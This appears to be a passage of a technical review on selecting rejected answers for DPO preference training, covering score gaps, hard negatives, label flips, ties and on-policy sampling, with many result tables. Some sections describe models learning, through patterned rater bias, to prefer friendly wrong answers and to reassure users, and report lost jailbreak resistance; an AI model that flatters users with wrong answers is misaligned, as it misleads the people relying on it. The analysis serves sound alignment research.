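| Lowest | 25.4 | 32.2 | 37.7 | 39.2 | 42.6 | 43.1 |
| −2 SD | | 29.6 | 38.8 | 44.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| −1 SD | | | 31.3 | 43.7 | 47.7 | 47.8 |
| Mean | | | | 36.0 | 47.8 | 47.7 |
| +1 SD | | | | | 34.6 | 38.1 |
| +2 SD | | | | | | 25.9 |

The column for chosen answers at +2 SD shows the effect of the gap. The win rate is 34.6% when the rejected answer is one SD below the chosen one. It rises to 47.8% at two SD below and stays there at three and four, which is the plateau that Geng and colleagues found. The pairings with a gap of exactly two SD show the effect of chosen quality. As both answers get better, the win rate rises from 38.8% to 43.7% to 47.8%, as Pan and colleagues would predict.

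The lowest-scoring answer is a poor choice for the rejected example. With 200 sampled answers, the common rule of pairing the highest with the lowest gives a win rate of 43.1%, while pairing an answer two standard deviations above the mean with one two below it gives 48.2%. The common rule's win rate rose from 45.2% with 5 samples to 46.9% with 20, then fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

Xiao and colleagues call the −2 SD position crucial, which is stronger than their numbers. For this model, rejecting the mean answer did just as well. Their other three models, with the highest answer always chosen, gave a mixed picture:

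| Starting model | Lowest rejected | −2 SD rejected | Mean rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned on chat data | 16.8 | 19.1 | 17.8 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on chat data | 15.9 | 19.6 | 17.3 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 33.5 | 34.2 | 28.9 |

For Mistral-7B-Instruct, rejecting the lowest-scoring answer did almost no harm, while an answer with a mean score was clearly too good to reject. This was the only model trained with β = 0.1 instead of 0.01. A larger β makes a pair's weight fade after a smaller change in probabilities, which might limit the damage from an extreme example, but one model isn't enough evidence to tell.

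If the scores follow a bell curve, as Xiao and colleagues assume, the lowest of 200 answers lies on average about 2.7 SD below the mean. Moving the rejected answer from −2 SD to the lowest is then a step of less than one SD, yet it lowered the trained model's performance by 5 points, while moving it from the mean to −2 SD did not lower performance at all. The size of the gap can hardly explain that. More likely, the lowest answer often has a different kind of fault, such as breaking off, repeating itself or being mis-scored by the reward model. Xiao and colleagues describe the result as overfitting, and they found that pairing the highest answer with the lowest gave the lowest training loss but not the best model.

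Their remedy is to reject the lowest-scoring of five random samples and choose the highest-scoring of all the samples. They use the lowest of five to approximate a sample two standard deviations below the mean, although on a bell curve it averages only about 1.2 below. The substitution still works because the results vary little in that range. With this method, win rates mostly rose as the number of samples increased, and it also worked with a second reward model.

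### What a wider gap adds to the update

To support the overfitting explanation, Xiao and colleagues put the reward model's scores into the DPO loss and argue that very wide gaps saturate it. But DPO computes its loss from implicit rewards, so the gap in the reward model's scores must affect training in some other way.

*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) works out the update for a simplified model in which a list of features φ(y) describes each answer and training adjusts one weight per feature. Call the weights v and the difference between the two answers' features δ = φ(y⁺) − φ(y⁻). The margin is then β v·δ, and a training step with learning rate η changes the weights by

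ηβ · σ(−β v·δ) · δ

The update points in the direction of δ. The weight usually starts at one half, in which case the first step makes v equal to ½ηβδ and the margin equal to ½ηβ²|δ|². A pair that differs twice as much in every feature therefore gets four times the margin.

A wide gap can therefore weaken the intended lesson. Suppose answers to the wifi prompt have just two features, safety and coherence. If the rejected answer is a fluent cracking guide, the pair might differ by 1 in safety and 0 in coherence, so |δ|² is 1. If it is garbled text that also mentions a cracking tool, the pair might differ by 1 in safety and 4 in coherence, so |δ|² is 17. A judge would report a wider gap for the second pair, and its loss would fall faster. But by the time both pairs reach the same margin, training on the second has moved the safety weight only a seventeenth as far. A real network has no fixed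 list of features, so the exact ratio means little, but the effect should run in the same direction whenever the extra badness is unrelated to the boundary.

This also makes training curves a poor guide to which pairs are best. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) splits UltraFeedback into three parts by the difference in ratings and trains on 5,000 pairs from each. Compared with narrow gaps, wide gaps led to a faster fall in loss, larger margins and a better-aligned final model. The feature model predicts the faster fall in loss for any pair that differs a lot, in whatever respect. The better final model may not be due to the gap alone, because on a rating scale with a top and a bottom, the widest gaps require highly rated chosen answers, so the split also varies chosen quality. The paper gives priority to wide-gap pairs, as in a curriculum that goes from easy to difficult, but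 doesn't recommend discarding narrow-gap ones. It connects the trouble with similar answers to likelihood displacement.

*ξ-DPO* (2026) sets the cut-off in the loss instead. It measures how far apart the model places the two answers before training and reduces the weight of pairs whose gap exceeds a margin ξ. Pairs whose rejected answer starts out more probable than the chosen one keep their full weight. The paper derives ξ from each dataset, using the 95th percentile of the gaps where they are generally small and the rankings reliable, and the 99.9th where they are large. The resulting margins differ substantially between datasets even when they retain the same share of pairs, so a numerical threshold copied from another dataset is probably wrong.

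### Rejecting what the model scores highly

In the sampling view of DPO, the best rejected answers are those the current model scores highly. Chen, Liu and colleagues tested this with Nectar, a dataset with seven ranked answers per prompt from various models. They used the top-ranked answer as the chosen one and dropped the second in case it was just as good, which left five candidates for rejection. For ordinary DPO, they picked one at random. Their method, MC-PO, draws one during training with a probability proportional to the exponential of its implicit reward. If one candidate has an implicit reward of 1 and the other four have 0, MC-PO picks the first about 40% of the time and each of the others about 15%.

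At the first step all implicit rewards are zero, so MC-PO also picks at random. Later it is more likely to pick wrong answers whose probability has risen most, or fallen least, since training began. Even an answer the model would almost never write can have a high implicit reward, because the reward measures how much the answer's probability has changed.

The table gives average win rates against GPT-4, with the standard deviation over three training runs. Arena-Hard is a second set of questions, and a Mistral model judged the answers to both sets. For the third model, Chen, Liu and colleagues used UltraFeedback prompts and the model's own answers.

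| Model | Benchmark | Random | By implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-SFT | AlpacaEval | 25.1 ± 6.8 | 30.9 ± 0.9 |
| Mistral-7B-SFT | Arena-Hard | 42.0 ± 11.9 | 52.8 ± 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-SFT | AlpacaEval | 33.7 ± 2.5 | 35.8 ± 0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-SFT | Arena-Hard | 60.3 ± 2.1 | 63.8 ± 0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval | 64.2 ± 1.0 | 66.9 ± 0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Arena-Hard | 75.9 ± 0.8 | 76.7 ± 0.2 |

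MC-PO has the higher average in all six comparisons, but both gains for the Mistral model and the first gain for Llama-3.1-8B-SFT are smaller than the standard deviation of the random runs. The clearest improvement is the 2.7 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval. MC-PO's results also varied less in every row, which could be a benefit in itself, although three runs give only a rough idea of the spread.

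Always rejecting the candidate with the highest implicit reward worked about as well as sampling when there were five candidates, but always rejecting the one with the lowest gave worse and more erratic results. When Chen, Liu and colleagues removed the better-ranked candidates, the advantage of both successful methods shrank. They attribute this to the lower quality of the remaining candidates, but there were also fewer to choose from.

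Drawing more rejected answers per prompt helped more when the draw favoured high-scoring candidates. Going from one rejected answer to three raised Llama-3.1-8B-SFT's AlpacaEval result from 35.8% to 37.4% with MC-PO, which favours high scores, and from 33.7% to 34.4% with random selection. Pairing the chosen answer with every candidate gave 34.2% and took four times as long to train. MC-PO adds about 30% to the training time.

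They also tried rejected answers that were hard to tell from the chosen ones only because the wording was nearly the same. For each prompt, they copied the chosen answer, switched two of its tokens and used the copy as the rejected answer. The resulting model won 1.1% of AlpacaEval comparisons. Just adding the copy to the candidates for the rejected answer, where random selection would pick it about one time in six, cut DPO's result from 33.7% to 23.6%.

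MC-PO fell less, from 35.8% to 29.0%. Chen, Liu and colleagues attribute this to MC-PO tending to pick candidates that are hard in meaning rather than near copies. But I would expect a near copy's implicit reward to rise almost as much as the chosen answer's, so MC-PO would pick near copies fairly often. That may be why it still lost almost 7 points.

### Solutions that are almost right

Hardness can be tested more cleanly in maths because a program can check the final answer. Lu and colleagues built a verifier that compares a solution with a reference and scores six kinds of error: drifting off the subject, missing or redundant steps, steps in the wrong order, contradictions, faulty formulas or arithmetic, and a wrong final answer. The weighted sum of these scores is a "wrongness" between 0 and 1. Starting from about 600,000 solutions by a 7B model, they discarded those that were trivially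 right or hopelessly wrong, and kept about 10,000 pairs whose rejected solution had a wrongness of 0.3 to 0.7 and a clear structural or logical flaw. They also looked for solutions that the model was confident in and that closely followed a good one.

In one example, John buys four notebooks at $3 each with a 10% discount and pays with a $20 bill. The rejected solution correctly finds the discounted total of $10.80, but then subtracts the undiscounted $12 from $20 and answers $8.00 instead of $9.20. Its wrongness is 0.37, mostly from the final answer.

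The figures below show accuracy on GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (harder competition problems) for a 1.5B Qwen model that had first been fine-tuned on maths.

| Training | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 65.2 | 76.3 |
| DPO on random right-over-wrong pairs | 64.1 ± 0.7 | 77.1 ± 0.5 |
| DPO on selected pairs | 67.1 ± 0.5 | 80.1 ± 0.4 |

Across three starting models, the selected pairs beat the random ones by 1.6 to 3.0 points on each benchmark, well outside the variation between runs. But the two sets of pairs differed in several ways. The verifier also tends to select chosen solutions with coherent reasoning, whereas the random pairs include solutions that reached the right number through faulty reasoning. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop on MATH to such solutions, so part of the improvement may come from better chosen answers.

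They also weighted the pairs with a formula that gives more weight to solutions in which the model has *low* confidence, although they selected for high confidence. The weighting is mild, since a pair with twice the average raw weight counts 1.3 times as much as an average pair, so selection probably accounts for most of the effect.

Even the notebook example has an unintended difference. The rejected solution calculates the discount per notebook and multiplies by four, while the chosen one takes 10% of the total. Both methods are correct, but training on this pair penalizes the per-notebook method along with the faulty subtraction.

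### Does clever selection beat chance?

A fair test would give every selection rule the same prompts, number of labels and amount of training. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for online DPO, changing only the judge and the rule for selecting pairs, and finds that random selection is hard to beat. This is consistent with Xiao and colleagues' finding that some rules do harm, since a rule can easily be worse than a sensible default even if no other rule is much better than that default.

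*Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) examines which pairs provably improve the objective the developers will evaluate. The feature model suggests why this is a better question than how wide the gap should be. If F is the objective, a small first step on a pair changes F by about ½ηβ times the inner product of F's gradient with δ. Whether the pair helps or harms therefore depends on the direction of δ, and a larger δ in the wrong direction does more harm.

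### What general benchmarks miss

Most of the evidence on gaps and hardness comes from AlpacaEval, or from averages over tests of knowledge and reasoning. These scores can rise while a particular boundary gets worse. Geng and colleagues also ran six safety tests on their models. Three measured how often a model refuses unsafe requests, and three measured how well it resists jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into complying with requests it would normally refuse. Higher scores are better on all six.

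| Preference data | 11 general benchmarks | Refuses unsafe requests | Resists jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 96.2 | 90.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 96.1 | 89.2 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 96.5 | 82.0 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 | 95.6 | 79.1 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 96.3 | 74.7 |

Models trained on data that gave higher scores on the general benchmarks lost more of their resistance to jailbreaks. Refusals of plain unsafe requests hardly changed, so a team that tested only those would have missed the problem too.

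Geng and colleagues suggest that the last row reflects the two models that wrote the answers. Qwen 3B, which wrote the chosen answers, is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B, which wrote the rejected ones (57.6 against 71.1). This may be part of the explanation, but it doesn't explain the Llama pairs. Llama 3B resists jailbreaks better than Llama 1B (80.5 against 74.4), yet training on its answers still lowered the model's score by 8 points. Geng and colleagues also conjecture that the prompts, which all four datasets share, expose few useful differences in safety.

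The plateau at a gap of 0.55 is likewise a finding about average ability. A single quality score mixes correctness, detail, tone and safety, so two pairs can have the same gap even if the chosen answer handles refusal better than the rejected one in the first pair and worse in the second. A team that wants its model to refuse the right requests would need to know how much the two answers differ on refusal, and a general reward model's score doesn't provide that.

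## What happens when the rejected answer is as good as the chosen one?

In preference data, a false negative is a rejected answer that is at least as good as the chosen one. The closer two answers are in quality, the easier it is to reject the better one by mistake. A moderate number of false negatives does limited harm if they are scattered at random, but much more if they have something in common.

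### How good answers end up rejected

People often disagree about which answer is better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual ratings behind two datasets that had published only combined verdicts. Even excluding cases of slight preference, annotators disagreed on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. In a sample checked by hand, length was the most common cause, contributing to 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones. Mistakes in an answer contributed to only 14% and 24%. In a fifth of the MultiPref disagreements, both answers were refusals and the annotators differed over how to refuse, so the chosen refusal was partly a matter of taste.

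When annotators disagree, a majority vote reduces their judgments to a single label, and an annotator who sees no difference may have to pick a winner anyway. Reward models trained on such labels are too confident. When annotators agreed, one large reward model gave its higher-scoring answer an average 84% chance of winning. The average was still 76% when most annotators had called the pair a tie.

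AI judges add errors of their own. Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling tools, sorted UltraFeedback by score and found answers rated 10 out of 10 whose critiques were highly negative. It traced the problem to a bug affecting about 2,000 examples. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) scored the answers in UltraFeedback and three other public datasets with a separate reward model, which agreed with the labels on only 70–80% of pairs. The reward model also makes mistakes, so the labels on the other 20–30% aren't necessarily wrong.

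For maths, a program usually compares the final answer with a reference. Such checkers rarely accept a wrong answer, but they often reject a right one, along with the sound reasoning that led to it. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, had two language models re-examine 226,000 answers that a widely used checker had marked wrong. Both models judged 38.5% of them correct. The checker had usually rejected these because of words in the answer, formatting or notation, such as an inequality where the reference has an interval. Three checkers tested in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) recognised only 35–58% of correct answers to less structured questions. The reference can also be wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such errors, reports that 11% of the reference solutions in the coding benchmark HumanEval are incorrect.

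When developers pair a large model's answer with a small model's, they assume without checking that the large model's answer is better, and sometimes it isn't.

### Random flips shrink the margin

Suppose one answer in a pair is clearly better, but the label is the wrong way round with probability e, whatever the answers say. Let m be the margin in favour of the better answer. The average DPO loss is then

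−(1 − e) log σ(m) − e log σ(−m)

Its derivative with respect to m is σ(m) − (1 − e). Setting this to zero gives σ(m) = 1 − e, so the best margin is

m = log[ (1 − e)/e ]

Every pair starts at m = 0, where flips change the derivative from −½ to −(½ − e). Flips therefore also weaken the initial gradient, multiplying it by 1 − 2e.

| Flip rate | Best margin | Initial push, compared with correct labels |
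|---|---|---|
| 0% | no limit | 100% |
| 5% | 2.9 | 90% |
| 20% | 1.4 | 60% |
| 30% | 0.8 | 40% |
| 50% | 0 | 0% |

The margin stops growing because DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the model ranks against their label. At a margin of 1.4, a correctly labelled pair has a weight of 0.2 and one with a flipped label has a weight of 0.8. If there are four correct labels for every flipped one, their opposing effects on the margin cancel.

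At the optimum, random flips at a rate below 50% shrink the margin but leave the better answer ahead. Because β is small, even a reduced margin can correspond to a large change in the odds. With β = 0.1, a margin of 1.4 means that training has multiplied the odds in favour of the better answer by about a million.

But a real pair usually has only one label, so the averaging has to happen across many similar pairs. A network that memorises individual pairs will also memorise the flipped ones. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) proves bounds on the resulting error and finds that the number of examples needed rises sharply when many labels are flipped or when good and bad answers are hard to separate.

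### Mistakes with a pattern move the boundary

Suppose a user asks, "My wifi password is 'password'. Is that okay?" The answer "No. Change it today." is correct but blunt, while "Sure, it's easy to remember!" is friendly but wrong. Imagine a dataset in which every pair has one correct and one wrong answer. In three quarters of the pairs, both answers have the same tone. In the rest, the correct answer is blunt and the wrong one is friendly. Two groups of raters label the pairs, one that makes random mistakes and one that is careful but dislikes bluntness.

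| Pairs | Careless raters: wrong labels | Best margin for the correct answer | Tone-sensitive raters: wrong labels | Best margin for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same tone (75%) | 20% | 1.4 | 5% | 2.9 |
| Correct answer blunt (25%) | 20% | 1.4 | 65% | −0.6 |
| All | 20% | | 20% | |

Both groups get 20% of the labels wrong, so a spot check of accuracy won't reveal the difference between them. The careless raters' labels still teach the model to prefer correct answers everywhere, while the tone-sensitive raters' labels teach it to prefer correct answers except when the wrong one is friendlier. With β = 0.1, a margin of −0.6 multiplies the odds in favour of the friendly wrong answer by nearly 500. Collecting more labels from the careless raters helps, but collecting more from the tone-sensitive raters only makes the model learn the exception more reliably.

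Real raters show milder forms of this. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) compared annotators' overall scores with the specific errors they had marked. Refusing to answer lowered the score most, while factual errors and inconsistencies lowered it much less.

*Helpful or Safe?* rescored 500 pairs from UltraFeedback. Two general reward models agreed with the labels 73.0% and 74.6% of the time, but a scorer trained on safety data agreed only 45.2% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. This is weak evidence that the labels favor unsafe answers, because a safety scorer has little to measure when both answers are harmless. It does suggest that the labels are poor training data for safety.

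### Training on labels known to be wrong

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) measured the damage from random flips by reversing a share of the labels in 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs and training a 1.5B Qwen model on the result. The table shows how often a reward model preferred this model's answers to those of a model trained by DPO on the original labels, averaged over three runs. A score of 50 means the reward model favored neither.

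| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| cDPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

Plain DPO loses about 4 points for each of the first two steps and 7 for the third. An older study, *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024), found a similar curve that gets much steeper when more than 40% of the labels are flipped. Training still helped at 45% and did harm only when the labels were completely random.

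The next two methods assume a known flip rate. cDPO, or conservative DPO, softens each label by using the averaged loss from the derivation above. The flips in the data already reduce the better answer's share of the weight, and softening the labels reduces it again. At a flip rate of 20%, the better answer gets only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the total weight, and the best margin drops from 1.4 to 0.75. This probably explains why cDPO does worse than making no correction.

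rDPO, or robust DPO, goes the other way and subtracts the expected effect of the flips. Write L(m) for −log σ(m), where m is now the margin in favour of the answer labelled as chosen. The loss, as given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is

[ (1 − e) L(m) − e L(−m) ] / (1 − 2e)

Averaged over random flips, the rDPO loss equals the ordinary DPO loss on correct labels. But with e = 0.2, the loss for a single pair is 1.33 L(m) − 0.33 L(−m), and its gradient with respect to the margin m never falls below 0.33 in magnitude, however large the margin gets. Each flipped pair therefore keeps pushing the model the wrong way throughout training, which may be why rDPO recovers only part of the lost performance.

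The last two methods treat each pair individually. RW-DPO, Luo and colleagues' own method, gives each pair a weight between 1 (trust the label) and 0 (reverse it), and lowers the weight only if the model strongly disagrees with the label. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) mixes three losses for each pair, one for a correct label, one for a flipped label and one for a tie. The proportions depend on the model's current margin.

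Both methods beat DPO at every flip rate, but finding the flipped labels can't be the whole reason. RW-DPO flagged only about 30% of the flipped pairs, along with 11–13% of the correct ones. PLC-DPO did no better than chance at choosing flipped pairs to correct. Cho and colleagues report better detection in their own test, where a flipped pair got a higher flip score than an unflipped one 73% of the time. Both methods also beat DPO on UltraFeedback's original labels, perhaps because those labels already contain mistakes, or because it helps in general to train less strongly on pairs that are implausible under the model.

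Labeling errors that follow a pattern are harder to correct than random ones. Luo and colleagues simulated preferences that depend on a list of features, so they knew the true direction of preference and could measure the angle between it and the learned direction. In one set of simulations they flipped preference labels at random, and in the other the flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference.

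| Training | Angle with random flips | Angle with patterned flips |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 9° | 9° |
| DPO | 22° | 34° |
| rDPO | 22° | 34° |
| PLC-DPO | 22° | 33° |
| RW-DPO | 22° | 32° |

These are averages over flip rates from 10% to 40%. The corrections mostly restore the strength of the preference, which flips had weakened, and hardly change its direction. RW-DPO and PLC-DPO use the model's own margins to assess labels, and a pattern in the labels distorts those margins too. Luo and colleagues prove that their method finds the right direction only if the initial DPO fit points roughly the right way, and they note that patterned flips can prevent that.

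*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) addresses this pattern by using the content of each pair to estimate the chance that its label was flipped. This could work for the blunt answers, but someone would first have to suspect that tone matters, because the labels look the same whether raters wrongly reject blunt answers or rightly dislike them.

### Ties

If two answers are equally good and a coin flip decides the label, e is 50% and the best margin is zero. Training on such pairs pushes the model to keep the ratio between the two answers' probabilities where the reference model had it. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested near-ties in translation in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. They sampled 32 translations of each sentence and paired the best with the worst, then added a second pair made of the two translations with the closest scores. With these near-ties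 included, DPO stayed closer to the reference model but translated worse.

Their remedy is to label ties as ties. One version uses a model of preference from 1967 by Rao and Kupper, in which an answer wins only if its lead exceeds a threshold α:

P(first wins) = σ(m − α), P(second wins) = σ(−m − α)

The remaining probability goes to a tie. With α = log 3, two equal answers each win a quarter of the time and tie half the time. For a pair labelled as a tie, the loss pulls the margin towards zero, whether it is positive or negative. With this loss, adding the near-ties did no harm. The main benefit over discarding them was that the model stayed closer to the reference.

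Cho and colleagues replaced up to 30% of UltraFeedback pairs with pairs in which both responses had exactly the same score. PLC-DPO's lead over DPO on the same data grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points. In a separate test, however, removing the tie loss from PLC-DPO lowered performance by 1.4 points on average, while removing the loss for flipped labels lowered it by 7.4.

When two answers are equally good, the harmless way to choose between them is at random. If a judge instead picks the longer answer whenever it sees no other difference, all the model learns from those pairs is to write longer answers.

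### Why unchecked labels can still work

The best evidence that wrong labels matter little comes from Geng and colleagues, who always labelled the larger model's answer as the better one. When they had GPT-4o relabel their best dataset, with answers from a 3B and a 1.5B Qwen model, it agreed with 80.5% of the labels. GPT-4o also makes mistakes, so the true error rate could be higher or lower than 19.5%. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average of 62.9 over 11 benchmarks, against 63.4 for the original labels. But GPT-4o's labels did better on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, scoring 62.4 against 57.7.

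Their proof for logistic regression points the same way. It allows any number of individual pairs to be wrong, as long as the chosen teacher is more accurate than the rejected one on average. But it needs one more condition. Give the true parameters, the student's and both teachers' length 1, and split each model's parameters into a part along the truth and a remainder, which represents its mistakes. Write a₀, a₁ and a₂ for the parts along the truth of the student, the chosen teacher and the rejected teacher, and E₀, E₁ and E₂ for their mistakes. Training improves the student at first if

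(a₁ − a₂)(1 − a₀²) > a₀ · E₀·(E₁ − E₂)

The left side is the useful signal. The right side measures how much more the chosen teacher shares the student's mistakes than the rejected teacher does. This difference is close to zero for randomly drawn teachers in high dimensions.

Systematic errors can break this condition. In the paper's example, the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, so the left side is 0.096. If the rejected teacher's mistakes are unrelated to the student's, the right side is 0.385 times the cosine similarity between the student's mistakes and the chosen teacher's. A similarity of just 0.25 would make training harmful from the first step, even though the chosen teacher is more accurate than the rejected one. Models trained on similar data could easily make mistakes that similar. For example, if the student and the larger model both tend to reassure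 users while the smaller model is too crude to do so, preferring the larger model's answers strengthens the student's habit.

### Harder pairs and the cost of filtering

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a rater picks the worse answer with probability 1/(1 + exp d), where d is the true difference in reward. When d is 0.5, that probability is 38%, so a developer who looks for rejected answers close in quality to the chosen one also gets more wrong labels. Picking rejected answers that the current model scores highly carries a similar risk, since a decent model often gives good answers high scores. In retrieval, most top-ranked unlabeled passages were found to be correct.

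These mistakes are also the hardest to find. Luo and colleagues prove that if flipped and correct labels are equally common, no method can achieve an error rate below 1/(1 + exp d) when judging from a single label whether it was flipped, even when given the true difference d. More labels help but cost more. With a difference of 1, the majority vote of five independent raters would still be wrong about 12% of the time.

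The alternative is to filter out suspicious pairs. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data by training Llama-3-8B with DPO on each cleaned dataset. The table shows the average score each trained model's answers received from a reward model that wasn't used in the cleaning.

| Cleaning | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
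| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o objects: remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o objects: flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Most of six reward models object: remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Most of six reward models object: flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| All six reward models object: remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |

Removing the pairs whose labels most of the reward models contradicted worked best on all four datasets, and removing pairs usually beat flipping their labels. When Yeh and Li read 50 of the flagged pairs in HelpSteer2, many had a poor prompt, such as a bare greeting, so the model would have learned little from either order of the answers. The filter in the last row removes only the pairs whose labels all six models contradicted. These are a subset of the pairs that the majority filter removes, yet removing them alone halved the score on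 PKU-SafeRLHF, while removing the larger set raised it. Results may vary a lot from run to run, so the smaller differences in the table are weak evidence.

Filtering can also discard pairs whose labels are right. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on half of a dataset and ranked the other half by DPO loss, so that the "difficult" pairs were those the models got most wrong. Leaving out the most difficult half of UltraFeedback improved the final model. But flipping the labels of the most difficult 40% of a smaller dataset didn't restore performance, so wrong labels were probably not the main problem. The best share of that smaller dataset to keep was 64% for a 3B model and 81% for a 14B model, so a filter tuned on the 3B model would discard pairs that the 14B model could learn from.

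Such a filter would do harm if applied to the tone-sensitive raters' labels. A model trained on half of those labels would learn to prefer friendly wrong answers to blunt correct ones. The pairs containing the 35% of blunt answers that the raters labelled correctly would then look the most difficult, and the filter would remove them first.

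## Should rejected answers come from the model being trained?

The model being trained is the obvious source of rejected answers. If it names a password-cracking tool in one of five answers to the wifi prompt, training can shift about 20% of its probability to better answers. Another model's guide to cracking passwords may be just as harmful, but if the model being trained would write it only once in a million attempts, making it even rarer has almost no direct benefit. Sampling from the model again during training also keeps the rejected answers current, because once it stops naming cracking tools, new samples show what it still gets wrong.

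Zhao and colleagues also point out that a language model continues from whatever it has already written, so one odd word early on can lead it into text that no careful author would have written. Training on the model's own answers improves how it continues after such a mistake, while answers from other sources can show it behaviour that it wouldn't yet reliably produce.

The main weakness of on-policy sampling is that it seldom produces rare failures. If the model names a cracking tool one time in a thousand, eight samples per prompt will include such an answer for only 0.8% of prompts. From 10,000 similar prompts, a team would get about 80 useful pairs, and the rest would differ in tone, length or detail. *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) also cites reports that a model's samples often begin with the same words, which makes them less diverse than answers from several models. Sampling from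 a large model also takes more computation, and *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* estimates that generating rejected answers takes about 108 times as much with a 72B model as with a 0.5B model.

### Different tasks, different winners

In 2024, researchers disagreed about how much on-policy data helps. Tajwar and colleagues recommended it in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. Ivison and colleagues found that it helped little and sometimes hurt. According to Li and Khashabi, some of these comparisons changed the training algorithm along with the data. Such a comparison might test DPO on a fixed dataset against PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains on new samples.

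Li and Khashabi used DPO and changed only where the answers came from. Their off-policy pairs used existing UltraFeedback answers by various models, while their on-policy pairs used answers sampled from the model they were about to train. In both cases a reward model picked the chosen and rejected answers. They split the AlpacaEval questions by subject. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 5.7 points higher in maths and 7.0 higher in coding with on-policy training than with off-policy training, but 2.9 points lower in creative writing and 3.3 lower in personal recommendations. Answer length did not explain the pattern.

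Each subject makes up only a small share of AlpacaEval's 805 questions, and the judge model doesn't run the code or check the calculations. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a maths problem usually has one right answer and the model's own errors show what keeps it from getting there. A story request can be answered well in many ways, and a model trained only on its own stories learns little about the others.

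Over all the questions, the two sources performed nearly equally, and a mixture that drew on both with equal probability beat either one alone. The table gives length-controlled win rates. All training runs used the same number of pairs.

| Model and prompts | Before DPO | Off-policy | On-policy | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT, UltraFeedback | 8.5 | 14.2 | 15.2 | 20.6 |
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT, HelpSteer2 | 8.5 | 14.7 | 15.3 | 21.1 |
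| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | 24.4 | 27.9 | 27.3 | 29.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, HelpSteer2 | 24.4 | 24.8 | 25.1 | 29.1 |

The average improvement of 6.03 points reported in the abstract matches only the Tülu rows. The same calculation for the Llama model gives 3.0. Mixing also beat two more complicated ways of combining the sources, by about 3 points for the Tülu model.

### Different models, different winners

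The best source also depends on the model. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models for two rounds each, with every combination of on-policy and off-policy pairs. The off-policy pairs again came from UltraFeedback, and the same judge model labelled all the pairs.

| First round | Second round | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 (2.7B) |
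|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Off-policy | – | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| On-policy | – | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Off-policy | Off-policy | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Off-policy | On-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| On-policy | Off-policy | 36.4 | about 22 | 5.7 |
| On-policy | On-policy | 44.5 | about 19 | 5.6 |

Llama-3, which had already been through preference training, always gained more from its own answers than from other models' answers. Zephyr, which had been through only supervised fine-tuning, did best when it was trained on other models' answers first and then on its own. Phi-2 hardly improved with any data, and its changes of a point or two could be due to chance.

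Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages. In the "preference injection" stage, a model needs diverse answers to learn what the judge prefers. In the "preference fine-tuning" stage, it needs good answers, and by then its own are the better source. Because the stages are defined partly by which data works better, the theory may only restate the results in the table. To avoid this, they propose a separate test that estimates whether the existing dataset or the model's own output is closer to the kind of text the judge prefers. They report that the test identifies the stage correctly and that the pattern extends to Qwen and Pythia models.

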